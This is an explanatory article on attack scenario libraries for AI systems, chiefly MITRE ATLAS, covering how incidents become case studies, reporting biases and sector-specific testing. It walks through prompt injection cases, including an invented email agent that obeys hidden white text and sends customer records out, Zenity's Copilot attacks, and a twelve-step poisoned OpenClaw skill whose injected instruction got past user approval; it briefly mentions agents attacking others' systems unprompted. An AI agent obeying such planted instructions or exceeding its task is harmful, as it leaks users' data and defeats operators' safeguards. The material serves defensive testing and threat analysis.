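# Attack scenario libraries for AI systems: attacker profiles, targeted applications and use in testing, sector by sector

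## What is an attack scenario library for AI systems?

An attack scenario library for AI systems is a collection of attacks on software that contains a machine-learning model. Its maintainers gather the attacks from published incidents and researchers' demonstrations, then break each one into steps described in a fixed vocabulary, so that an organisation with a similar system can decide what to test. The targets range from malware detectors and face recognition to chatbots and AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. The main public library is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), which the American non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains.

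Attack scenario libraries and taxonomies share many terms, but a tester uses a taxonomy to learn which kinds of attack exist and a library to find out who has carried them out, against what and by which steps. For example, the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), written for NIST, the American standards institute, classifies attacks by the type of model, the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

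### One attack in four forms

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to answer customer email. The agent reads each message, looks up the sender's record and replies without anyone's approval. An email arrives asking about a late pallet. It also contains an instruction below the signature, in white text on a white background, to send the names, addresses and open invoices of the last twenty customers to an email address outside the company. The agent sends the data and then answers the question about the pallet.

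The attack first becomes public through an incident report, which is an account by a victim, vendor, researcher, journalist or authority of something that happened to a deployed system. The freight company's report gives the date, the product, the number of customers affected and the repairs made since. The report omits the wording of the hidden paragraph so that others can't copy it, and the company cannot explain how the attacker knew that an agent was reading the mail. If a researcher had done the same thing only to show that it works, the result would be a demonstration, which MITRE calls an exercise.

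A library's staff then turn the report into a case study, a structured record of one incident or demonstration in steps. Each step has a tactic (the attacker's aim at that point), a technique (the general method) and a procedure (the exact way the attacker applied the method in this attack). When the freight company's agent mails out the records, the tactic is Exfiltration, the technique is misusing an agent's tools to send data out, and the procedure is the white paragraph with its twenty customers and outside address. Earlier steps would cover the email's arrival (Initial Access), the agent's acceptance of the hidden instruction (Execution) and the search through customer records (Collection). The case study puts the events in order and describes them in a vocabulary that makes them comparable with other cases. It leaves out anything that vocabulary doesn't cover, such as the cost to the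 company or the reason somebody had allowed the agent to write to strangers.

An attack scenario is a reusable description of an attacker, a target, a sequence of steps and a harm. It leaves out the freight company, the date and the product, and replaces them with a threat actor profile, which describes a type of attacker by motive, skill, resources, access and knowledge of the target. In this case, the attacker is an outsider of modest skill who can do no more than send an email and who wants customer data to sell. The scenario must also state the conditions for the attack: the assistant reads mail from strangers, can reach customer records and can write to outside addresses. A hospital's appointment assistant may meet all of them. But the case study supports only the claim that the attack worked once, against one product, so whoever writes the scenario is guessing that it would work elsewhere.

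A test case is a scenario made executable, with a set-up, an input, a success condition and a number of trials. The hospital's testers might copy their assistant into a closed environment, fill its database with fictitious patients, send it the same email fifty times and count how often a fictitious record reaches an outside address they control. They repeat the test because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. If six of the fifty trials succeed, the attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack reaches its stated goal, is 12 per cent. The attacker's motive no longer matters at this stage, and the test uses only one of the many possible wordings of the email. For longer attacks, testers write an emulation plan, a set of step-by-step instructions for reproducing a known attacker's behaviour.

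The freight company is invented, but researchers have carried out nearly the same attack. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes how Zenity, a security company, built a customer-service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modelled on one at the consultancy McKinsey, and attacked it by email. Zenity's researchers first sent prompts that made the agent disclose its sources and tools, then wrote a message that made it retrieve private customer data and email the data out. Microsoft fixed the fault, and the original prompts no longer work, although others may. In a second case, Zenity used an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot give a user the attacker's bank details for a wire transfer. In a third, which Aim Security discovered and named EchoLeak, an email made Copilot leak company data without the recipient opening the message or clicking on anything. There is no evidence that criminals used it.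 All three cases are demonstrations, and none of the incidents in ATLAS is a theft carried out through instructions hidden in an email, so anyone who ranks the freight scenario as likely has to rely on what researchers have demonstrated.

### Prompt injection, evasion, poisoning and model theft

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives its operator's instructions and everyone else's text in one stream, with no reliable way to tell them apart. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. For example, MathGPT, a public website, used a language model to turn maths questions into program code, which the site then ran. A visitor instead asked for code that would display the server's settings, and obtained the key the site used to pay for its model. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides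 the text in content that the model reads, such as the freight company's email.

Evasion means altering an input so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers at Skylight Cyber found that appending a certain string to a malicious file got it past the AI malware detector of the security firm Cylance. This did not change the detector, so an attacker who relies on evasion has to alter each new input.

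In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data, memory, model or add-on that an AI system relies on, and the damage continues after the attacker has stopped. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016 a group of users sent it abusive messages until it produced abuse unprompted, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. In 2025 someone published an add-on that let AI agents send email through the delivery service Postmark, waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then released a version that sent the attacker a blind copy of every message.

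Model theft means copying a model without its owner's permission. A thief can take the model file, or query the model many times and train a second model on the answers. A group at Berkeley demonstrated the second method on commercial translation services. On a larger scale, Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy abilities of its model Claude.

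One attack may combine several of these. A researcher who writes under the name Embrace the Red hid a prompt injection in a shared document, and the injection planted false facts in ChatGPT's memory that persisted across conversations. The attack began as injection and ended as poisoning, which is a good reason for a library to record the steps of each attack instead of giving it a single label.

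### AI as target, AI as tool

The phrase "AI attack" can mean an attack on an AI system (AI as target), as in all the examples so far, or the use of AI to attack something else (AI as tool). These have little in common. There is a large record of the second kind. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) describes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary* reports that Anthropic mapped 13,873 actions in those accounts. This is valuable evidence about criminals who use language models, but it helps very little with testing one's own chatbot.

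An AI agent may also attack without being told to, by breaking into somebody else's system while doing a legitimate task for its operator. The usual profile of a human attacker doesn't apply, because nobody has attacked the AI or chosen to attack with it. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026), an alert for company lawyers and security chiefs, separates "rogue AI incidents" from AI-enabled attacks, and a library should do the same.

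Many sources do not separate attacks on AI systems from attacks that use AI or from accidental failures. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarises a report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, in which criminals use AI to look for software flaws, testers talk an internal coding assistant into copying confidential code to an outside account, and an accounting agent gets stuck in a loop and makes more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour. Only the coding assistant was the target of an attack, and the accounting agent's failure involved no attacker.

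The OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that covers malfunctions and discrimination as well as attacks. @IT's *安全なAIモデルを使っても安心できない 攻撃者が狙う「AIの外側」* counts about 240 of the monitor's roughly 9,900 entries from August 2024 to August 2026, or about 2 per cent, as cases in which AI itself was the target. The monitor has no such category, so the figure depends on the article's own classification of the entries.

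ATLAS also includes some attacks that use AI without targeting it. One of its case studies concerns LAMEHUG, malware that queried a language model for commands to run on infected computers in Ukraine's security and defence sector. In other entries, AI is both the tool and the target. For example, ProKYC, a product sold to criminals, generates fake selfie videos to get past the face checks of cryptocurrency exchanges. Such a case belongs in a library of attacks on AI because the attacker has to deceive a model for the fraud to succeed.

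### MITRE ATLAS

According to *MITRE ATLAS*, by the training company CyberDefenders, MITRE created the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with Microsoft and others in October 2020 and relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021. MITRE (2021) kept its release notes in a repository that still has the old name, "advmlthreatmatrix".

The form comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older library of attacks on ordinary computer systems, which security teams use as a common language. ATT&CK lays out tactics as the columns of a table, the matrix, and lists under each tactic the techniques that serve it. ATLAS does the same with 16 tactics, 14 of which refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK. Only AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging are peculiar to AI. In the order of the July 2026 file, the tactics are:

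| Tactic | The attacker's aim |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information about the AI system for later use |
| Resource Development | Make, buy or steal what the attack will need |
| Initial Access | Get into the system |
| AI Model Access | Find a way to query, inspect or feed the model |
| Execution | Run malicious code by way of AI files or software |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold through restarts and changed passwords |
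| Privilege Escalation | Obtain higher permissions |
| Defense Evasion | Escape AI-enabled security software |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn the layout of the AI environment |
| Lateral Movement | Move on to other systems and components |
| Collection | Gather files and data worth having |
| AI Attack Staging | Tailor the attack to the target model |
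| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems |
| Exfiltration | Get the stolen material out |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data, or erode trust in them |

Few attacks pass through all sixteen, and some of the borrowed names fit AI poorly. For example, MITRE files prompt injection under Execution, a category for running malicious code, although the injected prompt can be plain English text in an email.

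MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, but the July ATLAS file still has the undivided tactic. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October then added AI techniques to ATT&CK. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) lists prompt injection and data theft through AI agents among them. An organisation that uses both libraries therefore has to avoid counting the same attack twice.

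ATLAS labels techniques by the platforms they apply to. Predictive AI covers models that classify or score, generative AI covers models that produce text or images, and agentic AI covers models that act through tools. The fourth label, Enterprise, covers techniques that don't require the attacker to interact with a model, such as searching a company's published research. ATLAS also grades each technique's maturity by the evidence behind it: feasible in research, demonstrated on a realistic system, or realized by a real attacker.

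ATLAS held 15 case studies in October 2021, when releases under that name began. It had 33 in September 2025, when MITRE's *Updates* (2025) appeared, and 68 in July 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), written by MITRE staff, attributes the recent growth to a project begun in 2024 with companies that include JPMorganChase, HCA Healthcare, Siemens and Microsoft, an easier way to submit cases, and a change to monthly releases. Some of the new entries also describe older events, such as a February 2024 attack on Google's Gemini that was added in November 2025. The increase in entries therefore does not show that attacks doubled.

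Of the 68 case studies, MITRE marks 18 as incidents and 50 as exercises. CyberDefenders' description of them as "real attacks on real systems" is therefore an overstatement. For example, Zenity's customer-service agent was a replica that its attackers built for the purpose.

### Who uses a library, and for what

Cunningham and Dotter's list of contributors to ATLAS includes banks, hospital groups, manufacturers and security vendors. The list shows that they help build ATLAS, but it is weaker evidence that any of them has changed a decision because of it. There is clearer evidence of what the maintainers and consultants recommend, and their recommendations concern four kinds of decision.

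In risk assessment, a team lists the ways somebody could attack a system and judges which ones are worth spending money to defend against. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends using the library for this because teams without a shared vocabulary tend to overlook risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise. The maturity grades help a team rank the attacks, because it can filter the matrix for techniques that real attackers have already used.

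In July 2026, MITRE added guidance on planning tests by AI red teams, groups of testers who play the attacker with the owner's permission. The team first draws a diagram of the system, including its data flows and the points where humans make decisions. It then writes down the assumed attacker's objectives, access, knowledge and resources, picks the matching behaviour from ATLAS, and ranks the resulting attacks by likelihood and severity. Before running any tests, it decides what will count as success and when to stop. For the freight company's assistant, the diagram alone would have shown that a single agent could both receive mail from strangers and write to strangers.

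Testers carry out the plan in exercises, either manually or with automated tools. Cunningham and Dotter describe a first set of scripts that replay prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and let the tester swap in different models. MITRE plans to connect these scripts to Caldera, its tool for automated attack emulation. Teams can then use the results for detection. The guidance on red teams recommends turning confirmed failures into monitoring rules, release requirements, or tests that are repeated after every change.

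MITRE sorts ATLAS by technique, and the file has no field for the victim's industry, so a bank or a ministry can't directly look up attacks on organisations like its own. Technique AML.T0015, for example, includes two people who deceived the face recognition of Shanghai's tax office and collected $77 million, a man who wore wigs to pass an identity check and claim unemployment benefit in California, and researchers who got malware past Cylance's antivirus software. A benefits agency would want to see the two frauds together, without the antivirus case. To get that view, somebody has to read the descriptions of the targets, assign each to a sector, and decide what to do with an entry whose target is "Hugging Face users", people who download models from a public website and may work in any sector.

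## Where do reports of attacks on AI come from, and which attacks go unreported?

A library can only include attacks that somebody noticed, recognised as attacks on AI and described. These descriptions come from databases of news coverage, lists of software flaws, disclosures by the companies involved and threat reports from AI developers. Some kinds of attack get into these sources far more easily than others, so the number of entries for each kind partly reflects how easy it is to report, and is an unreliable way to rank risks.

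### Databases built from news coverage

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects alleged harms and near misses involving AI systems. Journalists, researchers and users submit source documents, mostly news articles, and editors attach each one to a numbered incident. The editors check that the event fits their definition, but according to their guide they don't rule on every factual claim, so an entry's reliability depends on the journalism behind it.

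Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, up from just over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* appeared in 2024. The 2026 figures come from the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which reclassifies the same records and so isn't an independent count. Krawczyk and colleagues also found that nearly every incident has a title, a description, a date, an alleged deployer, a harmed party and a system. But the fields that attack scenario writers need most, which are the affected sector, the attacker's intent and the type of failure, are optional and mostly empty.

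The AI Incident Database has favoured publicly reported harm since its early days. According to its history, contributors ran Google searches, opened promising links in the first three pages of results, and left out anything hypothetical, academic or harmless. That rule would have excluded the demonstrations that make up most of ATLAS. *From Incidents to Insights (2025)* adds that the press prefers surprising or controversial events, that only a very small fraction of the events the press covers reach the database, and that nearly all the articles are in English.

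In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) compared nine collections of AI incidents and flaws and found that most rely on articles by third parties rather than accounts from the organisations involved. The OECD's monitor is the largest, with over 16,600 entries in July 2026, but by @IT's count very few of its recent entries are attacks on AI, so its size is little help to testers. The comparison lists 31 case studies for ATLAS at a time when ATLAS had 68, so some of the comparison's other totals may also be out of date.

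### Lists of flaws, and what vendors accept

Other records describe weaknesses, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The best established is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public list of numbered software flaws that dates from 1999. CVE suits flaws in code that a vendor can repair, and AI systems contain plenty of such code, but it suits models less well. Bieringer and colleagues argue that nearly every model has known weaknesses, which attackers can exploit in dozens or hundreds of ways, so another record of a vulnerable model adds little. They would rather collect evidence of which weaknesses attackers actually use.

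Even in ordinary code, a flaw may go unlisted if people disagree about whether it is one. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes how part of Ray, software that spreads AI work over many machines, accepted jobs without checking who had sent them. Security scans omitted the problem because people disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. For seven months, attackers ran their own jobs on other people's machines, stole sensitive information and mined cryptocurrency. One estimate put the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time at almost $1 billion.

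The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an attempt at a similar list for AI. Contributors submit weaknesses, and each receives a number, a short description and a category. The categories cover ethics and performance as well as security, so many entries have no attacker. One entry concerns a model that rated the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on AVID's website, while Bieringer and colleagues give a total of over 1,500 for July 2026. A bulk import or a different way of counting might explain the gap, but neither total is a number of attacks. Huntr, a commercial platform with over 2,300 entries, is more useful to testers in one respect, because its entries are reproducible.

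A researcher who finds a flaw often takes it to the vendor first, and the vendor's policy determines what happens next. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36 per cent had no public reporting channel and only 18 per cent mentioned AI in their policies. Ten of those policies allowed reports of prompt injection and four excluded them. Three allowed reports of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own safety rules, and eight excluded them. Google's reasons for excluding them were that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing it completely may not be feasible. Vendors sometimes fix AI flaws even when their policies don't mention AI, as Cursor, a maker of coding software, did with a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

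### Reports from the companies involved

In September 2024 MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing, a confidential channel for reporting incidents in AI systems that are in use. Trusted contributors submit reports and receive anonymised versions of other members' reports. Colter and colleagues list what is worth sharing: the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident. Partners in the wider project included Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, HCA Healthcare and Microsoft. Such a scheme can collect incidents that no journalist hears about, but outsiders can't count or check the reports because they don't receive them.

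AI developers also publish what they learn from policing their own services, as in Anthropic's study of banned accounts and OpenAI's reports on malicious use. Developers can see prompts and account details that victims and journalists cannot. But outside researchers have to trust the developer's selection and interpretation, which is why Piao and colleagues call for companies to share the data. Much of this material covers the use of AI as a tool for attacks, not attacks on AI. The exceptions are cases in which the developer is the victim, such as the copying of Claude that Anthropic alleges.

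The law also requires some reports. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. According to Bieringer and colleagues, the accompanying Code of Practice covers details such as the affected models, the root causes and any fail-safe measures. A freight company that only uses a model has no duty under Article 55 to report that its email agent sent customer records to a stranger. An attack stopped in time is also unlikely to count as a serious incident. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found guidelines for mandatory reporting in China, Brazil and Canada, some enacted and others only proposed.

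### Three attempts to count attacks

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 entries from the AI Incident Database into nine kinds of threat, but the paper contradicts itself about the result. Its description of the method says that unreliable outputs and bias are the most common failures, in contrast to the academic interest in attacks. Its results section lists 81 cases of misuse (61 per cent), 36 of unreliable outputs (27 per cent) and 7 of supply-chain problems (5 per cent), which leaves only 9 for the other six kinds, including bias. The two parts also cover different periods, 2019 to 2025 in the method and less than six months of 2025 in the results.

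The detailed counts are the better evidence, so the paper doesn't support a claim that bias is far more common than attacks. It doesn't support the opposite claim either, because the 61 per cent that Huwyler classes as "misuse" includes deepfakes, disinformation and employees' use of unapproved AI tools as well as prompt injection. Huwyler suggests that the count for bias is low because companies are reluctant to disclose internal failures, but that reluctance could equally lower the count for attacks.

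Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 incidents from the same database. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26 per cent of the incidents, failures and limitations of AI systems for 25 per cent, and misinformation for 15 per cent. The policies concentrated on technical problems such as model theft and altered inputs, which together made up less than 10 per cent. A broader grouping of security attacks and models' lack of capability or robustness reached 29 per cent, but it includes ordinary unreliability as well as attacks.

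The vendors may be right to worry about attacks that are rarely reported. Piao and colleagues point out that misinformation is easy to detect because it is meant to attract attention, and that its political importance brings press coverage. A thief who copies a model has every reason to avoid attention, and the vendor may prefer to fix the weakness quietly.

Asking companies directly avoids the dependence on newspapers. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether their AI systems had ever been circumvented. Twenty-four (17.3 per cent) said yes. But only five described something the researchers could class as an attack on machine learning, and two of those five, who both reported errors in self-driving vehicles, doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The other 19 described data breaches, stolen computing power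 and similar problems, or gave too little detail. In the clearest case of poisoning, employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers recruited participants before ChatGPT existed, through their own contacts and online communities, so the sample can't be used to estimate a rate for industry as a whole. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security (2023)* suggested that practitioners worried little about attacks because few outsiders had access to their models. That explanation fits poorly now that companies let strangers write to chatbots and email agents.

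The follow-up, *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), collects 32 security incidents, some from earlier reports and some newly gathered, but doesn't provide an attack rate either. Many of the incidents resulted from a failure to follow standard security and privacy practice. The attackers' motives were hard to study because the public accounts lacked information about the company and the application. The newer work by Huwyler, Piao and Krawczyk measures public records and vendors' policies, and doesn't repeat the question practitioners were asked in 2022.

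### How equal attacks leave unequal records

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring (2026)* describes entry into a public database as a funnel. Somebody has to recognise the harm as an AI failure, and word of it has to reach a person who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, which must also fit the database's definition of an incident. A failure at any stage keeps the incident out, so the biases at each stage multiply. For attacks on AI, a simplified version is:

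expected reports = deployments × attack rate × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

The attack rate here is the share of deployments attacked in a year, assuming no deployment is attacked more than once. The chance of disclosure is the share of detected attacks that become public.

Suppose that attackers are equally interested in two applications, an internal assistant that searches company documents and a public chatbot. The figures are invented:

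| | Document assistant | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks in a year, at 10 per cent | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks detected | 50 (50 per cent) | 90 (90 per cent) |
| Attacks disclosed | 1 (2 per cent of those detected) | 45 (50 per cent of those detected) |

The chatbot and the document assistant suffer the same number of attacks, but a ranking by reports would make the chatbot look 45 times as dangerous. Better detection accounts for a factor of 1.8, and more frequent disclosure accounts for the remaining factor of 25.

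The single report expected for the document assistant is an average. Each of its 100 attacks has a 1 per cent chance of becoming public, so if the attacks are independent, the chance of a year with no reports is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. An empty record is therefore weak evidence of safety. Changes in the number of reports can also mislead. If the disclosure rate for the document assistant rose from 2 to 6 per cent, its expected reports would triple even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

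To estimate an attack rate from reports, an analyst needs the other three numbers, which incident databases don't contain. The formula also treats all attacks on an application alike, although a chatbot's insulting reply and the silent theft of its customer data have very different chances of becoming public. Separate estimates for each type of attack are therefore safer.

### Press interest, credit, caution and duplicates

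Press interest makes an incident more likely to be disclosed and to be recorded in a database. According to the funnel paper, the incidents most likely to get that far are sudden, dramatic and clearly caused by AI, and they harm individual, English-speaking consumers who complain loudly. By those criteria, a chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral in the United States is much more likely to be recorded than the gradual poisoning of a quality-control model at a Korean parts supplier. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development (2025)* found that Tesla and Facebook had the most incidents of any deployers in the AI Incident Database, with 39 and 36. Both companies use a lot of AI, but they also get a lot of press coverage.

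Researchers who want credit or payment also add entries, but the formula excludes their demonstrations because it counts only malicious attacks. Money affects which demonstrations researchers attempt. About 40 per cent of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied pay for reports of flaws. Of the thirteen that publish separate prices for AI flaws, nine pay more than they do for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four pay less. If a vendor pays for reports of customer data leaked through prompt injection but rejects jailbreaks, researchers have good reason to look for leaks. A rise in published leaks may then reflect what the vendor pays for more than any change in criminal activity.

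Some attacks go unreported because victims are wary of disclosing them. According to Bieringer and colleagues, a company that discloses a conventional security problem has to coordinate its engineers, security staff, lawyers and communications team. Companies have further reasons to hesitate when the problem involves AI, because the evidence may include a model or training data they regard as a trade secret, and legal liability can remain unclear when nobody can establish where the weakness came from. Confidentiality concerns also led one person to decline to take part in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues. Governments may also suppress reports of terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons.

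Some attacks go unreported because the victims never learn of them. A company that discovers its customer data for sale may record an ordinary data breach without learning that its AI assistant sent the data out. Ordinary faults are also sometimes mistaken for attacks. One respondent to the 2022 survey described a malware detector that had got worse because one family of malware dominated its training data. This looked something like poisoning, but a badly configured filter had caused it.

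Duplicates can make a small number of attacks look like many. The AI Incident Database holds about four reports for every incident. *From Incidents to Insights* found that the reports on an incident often come from a single prolific submitter, so that ratio is a poor measure of public interest. The same event can also appear in several collections, so their totals can't be added together. Dataset names can also be misleading. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks in a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset", which can't be a count of ATLAS's case studies because there are far fewer of them.

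Merging the databases properly would also require common definitions. CSET found that the main incident databases define incidents and harms in conflicting ways. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* discusses three recorded cases that may not be AI incidents, depending on the definition, and recommends regular audits to find misclassified entries.

### Should companies have to report attacks?

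The best argument for compulsory reporting is that voluntary reporting leaves testers without the information they most need, which is evidence of what attackers do. Testers could try a practically unlimited number of inputs on a model, and Bieringer and colleagues argue that such evidence is the only practical way to narrow the choice. Many companies also build on the same models, so a report that identifies the exact model and version could warn others with the same weakness.

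In the invented example, if a legal duty to report raised the document assistant's disclosure rate to 50 per cent, the same as the chatbot's, its expected reports would go from 1 to 25. That would still be fewer than the chatbot's 45, because victims can't report attacks they haven't detected.

The most serious practical objection is that there could be too many reports. A conventional flaw is usually one fault in one program, whereas an attacker can send a model thousands of slightly different malicious inputs. Investigating each one fully would soon overwhelm the system, so Bieringer and colleagues want reports that are simple to complete. A higher threshold for reporting would also reduce the load, but it would leave out some attacks. Their definition of an AI security incident requires actual harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights, so EchoLeak, which is known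 only as a demonstration, wouldn't qualify. The choice of threshold matters because ETSI, a European standards body, has adopted their scheme as the basis for a reporting standard.

Publication can also help attackers. Researchers who find a flaw in conventional software normally give the vendor time to repair it before publishing it. This delay makes less sense when nobody knows how to repair a weakness in a model. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that companies collect malicious inputs and share them in batches, which would give providers time to restrict access or take other precautions. To protect trade secrets, a victim could identify the underlying cause and reproduce it on a public model. But this works only if the victim identifies the cause correctly, which may be impossible for some attacks on AI.

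Confidential sharing avoids some of these problems, since a company that would never publicly announce an attack might well describe it to a closed group. MITRE compares its scheme to the aviation industry's exchange of safety data. CSET prefers a hybrid of mandatory and voluntary reporting, which seems sensible because a duty to report only serious incidents would still miss failed attempts.

Anonymising a confidentially shared account of an attack may remove the details that make it useful. Grosse and colleagues had trouble studying attackers' motives because the published accounts contained too little detail about the companies and applications. Someone writing attack scenarios for hospitals needs to know that the victim was a hospital, that the target was an appointment assistant, and what the assistant could read and send. They don't need the hospital's name, but in a small country with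 three large hospitals, the other details may be enough to identify it.

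## How does a reported attack become a library entry?

An analyst who turns a report into a case study works from an account written for another purpose, such as calming customers or announcing a discovery. The analyst must establish what happened and in what order, then choose a technique for each step from a fixed list. Careful analysts make these choices differently, and a tester using the library sees only the result.

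### From report to entry in nine stages

Libraries vary in how formally they do this work, but it comes down to nine stages:

1. Choose the reports. According to Colter and colleagues, MITRE looks for real attacks and realistic red-team exercises.
2. Merge duplicates. In July 2025 a GitHub user planted an instruction to delete files and cloud resources in Amazon Q, a coding assistant. ATLAS has a single entry for this attack with five references, among them Amazon's security bulletin, a news article and the altered code.
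3. Grade the evidence. The analyst separates what the report's writer observed from what the writer supposed, and decides whether the case is an incident or an exercise.
4. Rebuild the sequence. A news article may start with the damage, whereas a case study starts with the attacker's preparations, which the analyst may have to work out backwards.
5. Map each step to a tactic and a technique, and describe the procedure in a sentence or two.
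6. Record the target and the attacker.
7. Attach mitigations, which are defences against the attack. In ATLAS these belong to techniques, not to case studies, so a new case gets its defences through the techniques the analyst picks. A wrong technique brings the wrong defences with it.
8. Have a second person review the entry, ideally by coding the report without seeing the first analyst's choices.
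9. Publish the entry, and revise it when new facts or new techniques appear.

This process can take days or months. MITRE entered the Amazon Q attack in January 2026, six months after it happened. It entered four attacks on the AI agent OpenClaw much faster, on 6 February 2026, three days after the last of them. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new type of publication, the Rapid Response Report, for major events of this kind. MITRE has since revised two of the four OpenClaw entries, which is reasonable given that they were available within days.

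### The fields of a case study

The ATLAS data file stores every case study in the same format. The example below is AML.CS0049, in which a security researcher spread a poisoned add-on for OpenClaw, an assistant then called ClawdBot.

| Field | Content for AML.CS0049 |
|---|---|
| Name | Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill |
| Description | A summary in one paragraph |
| References | One post on X by the researcher |
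| Type | Exercise |
| Actor | Jamieson O'Reilly |
| Target | ClawdBot (now OpenClaw) |
| Date | 26 January 2026 |
| Date granularity | Day |
| Created | 6 February 2026 |
| Modified | 31 July 2026 |
| Steps | Twelve, each with a number, a tactic, a technique, a description and the number of the step that follows |

Incidents also have a field for who reported them, such as Amazon for the Amazon Q incident. The date granularity shows how precise the date is. For the poisoned Postmark add-on, MITRE gives 1 September 2025 with a granularity of "Month", so the day is only a placeholder. Because each step points to the next, a case can also branch. In one attack on ChatGPT, one branch ends with the theft of data, while another goes on to collect the email addresses of further victims.

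The actor field holds only a name, which for Postmark is "Unknown Bad Actor". Anyone who wants a threat actor profile has to infer the attacker's skill, access and knowledge from the steps, and usually has to guess the motive.

### A poisoned add-on in twelve steps

OpenClaw is a personal AI assistant that people run on their own devices and instruct through chat apps. Users can extend it with "skills", packages of files and instructions that they download from a public registry called ClawdHub. O'Reilly wanted to show that a stranger could use a skill to take control of other people's agents.

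The table lists the twelve steps in order. The last column, which has no counterpart in ATLAS, separates what O'Reilly did or could observe from what somebody had to infer.

| Step | Tactic | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resource Development | The researcher sets up a web server that logs requests | His own act |
| 2 | Resource Development | He registers a web address similar to the registry's | His own act |
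| 3 | Resource Development | He writes a prompt injection that tells an agent to contact his server | His own act |
| 4 | Resource Development | He puts it in a skill and publishes the skill | His own act |
| 5 | Defense Evasion | He inflates the skill's download count with a script | His own act |
| 6 | Initial Access | Users download the skill | Implied by the requests to his server |
| 7 | Persistence | The installed skill changes how the agent handles certain requests | Follows from the skill's design |
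| 8 | Execution | A user asks a question that activates the skill | Implied by the requests |
| 9 | Execution | The agent reads the skill's files and follows the injected instruction | Implied by the requests |
| 10 | Defense Evasion | The agent asks for permission, and the user mistakes the address for the real one and agrees | Consent implied, reason inferred |
| 11 | Privilege Escalation | The agent runs the command with its command-line tool | Implied by the requests |
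| 12 | Impact | The user receives a warning, where a criminal could have stolen data or installed malware | Warning real, harms hypothetical |

The tenth step is the least certain. A server log can show that a request arrived, which means somebody or something allowed it, but not why. Some users may have looked at the address and thought it genuine, as the entry claims, while others may approve every request without reading it. The difference matters to a tester because a clearer display of web addresses would help only the users who read them.

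The same step raises doubt about human approval of an agent's actions, which MITRE's (2026) report on the investigation lists as a mitigation for data theft and destruction through an agent's tools. In this attack, the agent asked for approval and the users gave it. A team that looks up the techniques and adopts the listed mitigation could end up with a safeguard that this attack got past.

The entry is also inconsistent about the target. Its target field names ClawdBot, and its summary describes ClawdBot running the command, but the steps attribute these actions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A hospital that uses only one of the two products can't tell from the entry whether anyone has shown that the attack works on that product, and would have to check O'Reilly's post.

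MITRE's report also mentions more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, although it does connect them with a "false sense of trust". According to the data file, a script produced the extra downloads, and 16 people downloaded and ran the skill in the first eight hours, so 16 is the number to use when estimating how many people fell for it.

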